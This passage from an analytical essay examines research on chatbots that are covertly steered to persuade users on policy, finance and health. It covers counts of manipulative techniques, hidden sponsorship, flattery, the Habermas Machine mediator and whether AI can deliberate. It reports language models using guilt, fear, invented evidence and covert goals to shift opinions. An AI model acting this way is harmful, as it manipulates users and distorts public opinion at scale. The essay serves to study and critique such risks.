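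The effect in finance is large partly because the model was compared with cards that strengthened the views of only 17% of participants, while the health cards strengthened the views of 58%. The health cards contained purported focus-group reviews, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

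Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on the model's side in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. DeliberationBench's results, which come only from Americans, may therefore not apply to other countries.

### Why propensity did not consistently predict efficacy

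In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the eight manipulative techniques under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. However, none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses these techniques (propensity) does not consistently predict how much it influences people (efficacy). Developers therefore can't reliably estimate how much a model would manipulate people just by counting techniques before releasing it.

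The experiment cannot rule out a useful gain from manipulation. The researchers compared the two kinds of steering on 12 outcomes across all three domains, and explicit steering had the larger effect on every outcome, though often by very little. The differences were statistically significant for strengthened views in finance and for both belief measures in health. The 12 comparisons are not independent, because the same people supplied several outcomes, but the pattern is consistent with a small effect. On policy, the share of people changing sides differed by about 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 10.

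All three significant differences also come from domains where the researchers did not report how often the model used the techniques. They counted techniques only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their automated judge only on replies about policy. The finding that higher propensity does not always mean higher efficacy therefore rests mainly on policy, one of the three domains.

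The researchers also checked whether particular techniques were associated with changes of mind. Users were less likely to move towards the model's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a model may appeal to fear or guilt in response to a user's resistance. Those appeals would then be correlated with failure even if they helped a little.

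Errors in counting the techniques would also weaken these correlations, just as noise weakens the association in DeliberationBench. The automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on difficult ones. Experts' agreement scores were 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People evidently disagree about what counts as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency, and using an automated judge cannot resolve that disagreement.

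The result for non-explicit steering may matter more in practice. Even without instructions to manipulate, the model used at least one of the techniques in about one reply in eleven. Smith and colleagues cite a similar finding by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without instructions on which tactics to use. A business that gives a chatbot a sales target may therefore get some manipulation without asking for it.

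Participants seem to have noticed little of the steering. In the policy conversations, the chatbot secretly argued for one side under both non-explicit and explicit steering. Participants rated whether it had given them a balanced and objective perspective on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.7 under non-explicit steering and 3.5 under explicit steering. Ratings of its helpfulness were almost identical.

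Both research teams are interested in replacing some human participants with simulated ones. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen new models with simulated users and run experiments on people only when the results look unusual. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant in some policy conversations. Under explicit steering, 64.5% of replies in these conversations contained a manipulative technique, compared with 30.3% in conversations with people. Under non-explicit steering, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. Both settings showed more manipulation under explicit steering, but the rates were more than twice as high with simulated participants. Simulation may still be good enough for choosing which models to examine if researchers check the results against people, as Kroner Dale and colleagues intend to do.

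### What each design misses

The table applies both designs to the four questionable ranked-choice conversations and to one where the chatbot tells the user that only selfish people oppose the reform. It assumes that poll participants became more favourable to ranked-choice voting and that many users have each kind of conversation.

| Conversation | Would the comparison with polls detect a problem? | Would the count of eight techniques? |
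|---|---|---|
| One-sided but true | No, unless the chatbot argued against the reform | No |
| Partly invented | No, unless the inventions favoured the other side | No, since invented evidence is not on the list |
| Agreeable | Perhaps, because opinions would spread out | No |
| Sponsored | No, unless the client wanted a no vote | No, if the replies match the balanced ones |
| Guilt-tripping, in favour of the reform | No | Yes |

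Counting techniques would reveal nothing wrong with any of the original four. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight techniques that the experts they consulted considered the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. But the list leaves out selective use of the truth, flattery and hidden sponsorship. They also define rational persuasion as requiring transparent goals, so every conversation in which their model pursued its covert goal violated that condition, even if it contained none of the eight techniques. A longer list would help detect flattery and invented studies, but to detect omissions, the judge would also need to know which arguments belonged in the reply.

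The comparison with polls could reveal that a model moved users away from the conclusions people reach in deliberation, or pushed supporters and opponents further apart. It could do so even if every sentence looked harmless, because it doesn't depend on recognising particular techniques. But it can't identify a conversation that wronged someone without changing their mind. If a user resists a guilt trip, their opinion doesn't shift, so the comparison misses the attempt, though a count of techniques would still include it.

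Researchers could combine the two designs by using the DeliberationBench proposals and randomly assigning people to an ordinary chatbot, a one-sided one or an openly manipulative one. They could compare the opinion changes with those in the polls, count unfair techniques in the transcripts, and ask users about important facts the chatbot left out. This would show whether chatbots that use unfair techniques also change opinions differently from the polls, and whether either measure predicts how well informed people are afterwards. Detecting a hidden sponsor would still require evidence from outside the conversations, such as the chatbot's instructions.

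## Whether the standards of a forum fit a chatbot

DeliberationBench evaluates private conversations with a chatbot by comparing them with what happened when a few hundred citizens discussed the same proposals together. Even a perfect comparison would be of little use if the standards of a forum did not apply to a chatbot. A chatbot differs from the members of a forum in several ways, which affect different criteria.

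### How the conversation differs

The people who met in Dallas would have to live with the policies they discussed, but a chatbot has no vote in the referendum and will never fill in a ballot. This difference mainly affects access to representative viewpoints. A random sample includes people who hold the various positions and can correct misdescriptions of them. A voter with poor eyesight can tell her group what a longer ballot would mean for her, but a chatbot may not mention such voters unless the user asks.

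Conversations with a chatbot also lack real reciprocity. Forum participants who try to change other people's minds may change their own. A chatbot may write "good point" and revise its answer, but the next user will usually get the same model. Engagement is therefore only partly possible. The user can consider an objection and answer it, but if the chatbot concedes easily, its concession is poor evidence that the user's answer was good.

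Accountability gives participants in a forum a reason to be truthful, since someone who invents a study may have to face the group the next day. A chatbot cannot be embarrassed, so fact-checkers, regulators and the developer's own tests have to catch more of its false claims. Users also don't have to justify their conclusions to anyone, so they have one less reason than forum participants to think carefully.

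Habermas's demand for sincerity is hard to apply to a chatbot. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models reply to posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly all the replies expressed trust in the poster, often with the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed a poster's mind. In 83% of cases, raters thought the model's reply was more likely than the human comment to change the poster's mind, although no poster saw the models' replies. If a model writes "I understand your perspective" to everyone, users cannot tell from the phrase whether it has understood them. A chatbot can meet Fishkin's criteria without being sincere, but users then need to know who set it up and for what purpose.

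A conversation with a chatbot is private, so nobody can interrupt the user or look down on them, and the objection that confident lawyers dominate nervous cleaners is much weaker. But nobody else sees what the chatbot writes. Suppose one person in twenty would recognise that the turnout study was invented. If people's knowledge is independent, the chance that at least one person in a group of 13 would recognise this is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%, compared with 5% for a user alone.

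Finally, chatbot users choose the topic, whereas the organisers of a forum make sure that everyone meets the main arguments. Someone who asks a chatbot only how officials count the ballots has not asked for any arguments, and requiring full balance in every answer would override that choice. A chatbot could answer the question and then offer to set out the arguments on both sides, leaving the user free to decline.

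### One speaker for millions

A forum contains many speakers, but millions of people may talk to the same model. Suppose a million voters each talk to a different persuader, and each persuader pushes at random towards yes or no. The pushes average zero, with a standard deviation of one point on the scale from 0 to 10. If they are independent, the standard deviation of the average push is

1/√1,000,000 = 0.001.

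Many individual voters change their opinions a lot, but the changes almost cancel out, so the average moves by only about 0.001 points. If all million voters instead talk to one chatbot with a half-point lean towards yes, the average moves by half a point, which is 500 times as far.

A half-point shift in opinion could decide a referendum. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on 5, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and everyone above 5 votes yes. Moving everyone up by half a point raises the yes vote from 50% to about 58%. If only a tenth of voters used the chatbot, the yes vote would still rise to 50.8%.

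Human persuaders are not fully independent, because many of them read the same newspapers or work for the same campaigns. If each persuader's push has a standard deviation of one point and any two pushes have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average across N persuaders is about √(1/N + r) points. With a million persuaders, even a correlation of 0.01 raises it from 0.001 to 0.1 points. Chatbots therefore worsen the existing problem of correlated persuasion, and several competing models help only if their leanings differ. Röttger and colleagues found that models' default positions were very similar, and Hewitt and colleagues found much the same for their effects on opinion.

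A half-point lean would be impossible to detect in one conversation, but researchers could find it by averaging over a few hundred. They would then have to find the cause, because good arguments also moved the participants in Dallas in particular directions, so a shared shift doesn't prove unfairness. Such a shift is still a reason to examine which arguments the model selects, since even a small fault in the selection affects everybody.

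### Whether a chatbot can be a partner

Pressly (2026), in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, a workshop draft, argues that AI agents cannot be full partners in democratic deliberation. The argument does not depend on the faults of present systems. Pressly imagines Citibot, a publicly owned, open-source chatbot that is free to everyone and at least as good at discussion as people are. It still fails several conditions:

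- Partners can recognise that they might have been in each other's place, but nobody could have been born a computer program.
- Partners have equal standing. A user can summon Citibot and close it, but Citibot cannot do either to the user.
- Partners are accountable to each other and live under the laws they make, which entitles them to demand reasons from each other. People can alter or delete a program, but they cannot punish it.
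- Partners share a world, so they must go on living alongside each other after the argument ends.

Being able to give and receive reasons is therefore not enough. Pressly points out that a king can discuss tax policy with an adviser, but this does not make their conversation democratic.

This is a good argument against replacing public deliberation with conversations between citizens and chatbots. People who lose a vote have a reason to accept the result if their fellow citizens took their arguments seriously, and Citibot cannot do that on other citizens' behalf. But the example of the king shows the argument's limits. If the adviser gives him accurate information and sound reasons, he may change his mind legitimately, even though the two are not equals. Pressly's conditions concern what makes a collective decision democratic, not whether one person's opinion changed legitimately.

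Pressly also worries about chatbots that people use only to practise or prepare for discussion. People used to a patient, well-informed chatbot may lose patience with their neighbours, just as people used to smartphones find an older phone's keypad slow. Relying on the chatbot may also leave them less able to judge arguments for themselves. As evidence, Pressly cites a study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. This evidence is indirect, because the students were writing essays rather than discussing politics. If the worry is justified, though, a standard applied to one conversation at a time would miss the harm, because habitual use could do damage even if each conversation were fair.

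*AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes proposals to model AI on citizens' forums on the broader ground that deliberation is only one aspect of democracy.

### Whether language models can deliberate

A different objection is that language models imitate deliberation without doing what makes it valuable. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents answered a survey before and after two rounds of discussion. In the rest, they answered the survey twice with no discussion in between.

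Flechtner measured the quality of the agents' reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "voters should find the ballot easy", and rank several policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings (r_C) and the correlation between their rankings (r_P). The index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |r_C − r_P| over all pairs.

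If two voters have an r_C of 0.8 and an r_P of 0.7, the gap is 0.1 and their index is 0.8. If r_C stays at 0.8 but they rank the policies in unrelated ways (r_P = 0), the index falls to −0.6. Opponents with correlations of −0.5 on both get the maximum of 1, because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about what matters.

| Measure | Human forums | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
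| Quality of discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Rise in the index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of views beforehand | 18.8 | about 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

The models were about as respectful as people and justified their views about as much, but their index rose less than a third as much. The 0.029 figure comes from runs whose instructions explained how to deliberate. The models did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their index fell on some ethically contested ones. In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints drawn from real participants. This made the groups more diverse than human ones but did not improve their reasoning scores.

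The difference in reasoning is less certain than the averages suggest, because the 95% intervals for the rise in the index overlap (−0.004 to 0.076 for models and 0.026 to 0.196 for people). The models' two rounds of discussion were also much shorter than a typical citizens' assembly. The difference in diversity is clearer, and suggests that several copies of a chatbot cannot replace several citizens as a source of viewpoints.

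The models' discussions show that polite, well-justified text is weak evidence that anyone has weighed competing reasons. Researchers who score a conversation only on the chatbot's side could therefore overrate it. Because no person took part in the discussions, they do not show what someone gains from talking to a chatbot.

Flechtner concludes that people may use language models as tools, while deciding for themselves what counts as a good reason, but should not yet treat them as participants whose reasoning carries weight of its own. Flechtner also holds that someone who argues with a chatbot about a contested question is already treating it as a participant. This second claim is too broad, because a supporter of ranked-choice voting can argue with a chatbot to find weak points in their own case without giving any weight to its apparent opinion.

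### What forums and chatbots share

Forums also rely on sources that do not meet Pressly's conditions. Participants cannot persuade a printed briefing, punish it or ask whether it is sincere, yet organisers rightly require it to be accurate and balanced. Expert panels answer questions without being the participants' equals. A chatbot that explains ranked-choice voting resembles a briefing or a panel more than a fellow participant. The criteria for briefings therefore apply to it even if the criteria for participants do not. Goodin and Niemeyer found that jurors changed their minds mostly while taking in information, which supports this view.

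The safeguards are harder to apply to a chatbot. People on opposing sides of an issue check a deliberative poll's briefing before participants read it and discuss it with people who disagree with them. A chatbot writes its answer on the spot, and the user may never discuss it with anyone.

Chatbots can also reach people whom forums miss. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists distance, disability, caring responsibilities and minority languages among the barriers to taking part. AI tools can translate material, explain it in plain language and let people contribute when they have time. Someone caring for a parent may not be able to spend a weekend in Dallas but could ask a chatbot about the referendum late at night.

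Weinberg also warns that tailoring background material to each person can leave people in the same discussion with different sets of facts. The same problem can arise after a private conversation with a chatbot, since the user may later argue about the referendum with a neighbour whose chatbot selected different facts. Chatbots would reduce this problem if they explained the same core facts to everyone, in words that suit each person.

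### AI as a mediator

So far the chatbot has been an *interlocutor*, which supplies arguments to the user. An AI *mediator* works with what people want to tell each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*, tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

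1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines these predictions in a simulated ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the drafts that did best, then privately criticise the winner.
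5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements. The members rank these and choose between the original winner and the new one.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. The researchers had trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but the researchers found that people endorsed them more strongly even after adjusting for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators could not revise their statements after criticism, so the experiment does not show whether they or the machine would have done better over the whole process.

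In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64–68% of the time. Revisions that used the criticisms also did better than ones written without them, so the preference did not come only from seeing a second version. Agreement within groups rose after mediation, but not when people exchanged opinions directly. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scored 60 points and an evenly split one scored zero.

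An article in *Communications of the ACM* accepts the statistics but objects that the system rests on an overly simple view of deliberation. Flechtner argues more specifically that a highly ranked statement may show that participants reasoned their way to common ground, or only that the machine produced wording nobody minded. The fall in division doesn't show which is true, because people also learn from a group statement what the others think, and some may move towards that view to fit in. Flechtner suggests measuring the Deliberative Reason Index in such groups, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

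The rule for choosing a statement also involves a judgement about fairness. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later paper about the Habermas Machine, describes a predecessor that compared several such rules. Suppose four members of a group would rate statement A at 6 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement B at 4. A rule that maximises the average rating selects A, which averages 5 to B's 4, while a rule that protects the least satisfied member selects B. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead, partly because one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's. The paper adds that the machine's predictions could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would weaken their influence on the result.

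Small minorities may fare worse in large consultations. Weinberg imagines 10,000 people commenting on a transport plan. Two hundred of them worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, but the summary puts their concern into a vague category or drops it. According to the later paper, the Habermas Machine at first gave minorities weight in proportion to their size, and gave them more than proportional weight after the criticisms. But this result does not show what would happen in a large consultation, because one dissenter in a group of five is 20% of the group, while Weinberg's 200 commenters are only 2% of theirs.

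A mediator can also improve a conversation without changing anyone's opinion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their positions on policy did not change. Pressly replies that people may be tolerating opposing views only as an AI words them, and may be no more patient with the people who hold them.

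Some of the criteria fit a mediator better than a conversation partner, because a mediator works with the viewpoints of people who have a stake in the issue. Whether those viewpoints are representative depends on who was invited. Truthfulness also requires the mediator to be faithful to what the participants wrote. The Habermas Machine is weak on engagement, because its users respond to a joint statement and never have to answer each other.

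### Willingness to take part

Participants in these experiments had already agreed to use AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans about discussions in which either people or AI would do tasks such as summarising arguments and checking facts. The share willing to take part was 47.4% when people would do the task and 40.0% when AI would. The share who expected a good discussion was 56.9% with people and 47.5% with AI. Among those who had no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people.

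Respondents only read short descriptions. Some might change their minds after trying such a system, but people who refuse to take part won't try it. The drop was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, so using AI may bring in some people whom forums miss while keeping others away. The same could be true of private chatbots, so a developer cannot assume that its users represent the public, even if it has millions of them.

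### Adviser, teacher, reference work or advocate

If a chatbot is not a fellow citizen, another model may suit it better. The table compares four alternatives. Each would keep some of the criteria and relax others.

| Model | Keeps | Relaxes or drops |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Truthfulness, open aims, engagement with the user's own reasons | The full range of viewpoints, if some do not bear on the user's goals |
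| Teacher | Truthfulness, open aims, engagement, the main viewpoints | The user's control of the agenda, and space in proportion to public opinion |
| Reference work | Truthfulness, open aims, representative viewpoints | Engagement |
| Advocate | Accuracy, open aims | Balance, and engagement beyond answering objections |

An adviser may recommend how to vote. If a user says they care most about every ballot counting in the final round, an adviser can tell them that ranked-choice voting may disappoint them. Users often want this kind of advice, but it requires the most trust in the chatbot's own judgement, and Flechtner thinks models have not earned such trust on contested questions. Advising also makes a bias repeated across conversations more dangerous, because it can mislead many users, whereas a human adviser who favours one side misleads only a few clients.

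A chatbot that acted as a teacher would make the user do more of the thinking, such as by asking how they would answer the best objection. This would keep the most valuable part of a forum's demand for engagement. But teachers usually have a course to get through and some authority over their pupils, whereas an adult who asks a chatbot how officials count the ballots may not want a lesson.

A reference work demands the least of users. Like a chatbot, an encyclopaedia addresses millions of people, but everyone can see the same article and critics can correct it, whereas a chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user. Developers could partly make up for this by publishing the account of each referendum that their chatbot is supposed to follow. Both campaigns could then check it, as the advisers to a deliberative poll check its briefing.

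A chatbot may act as an advocate when the user has asked for one side and can easily get the other. It may choose which arguments to present, as long as it doesn't invent evidence.

Users can move a chatbot between these roles within minutes, for example by asking how the count works, then which way to vote, then for a leaflet to give to a neighbour. The chatbot can apply different standards to each request if it makes clear which role it is taking. The sponsored chatbot's user thinks they are consulting a reference work, but the committee has set it up as an advocate.
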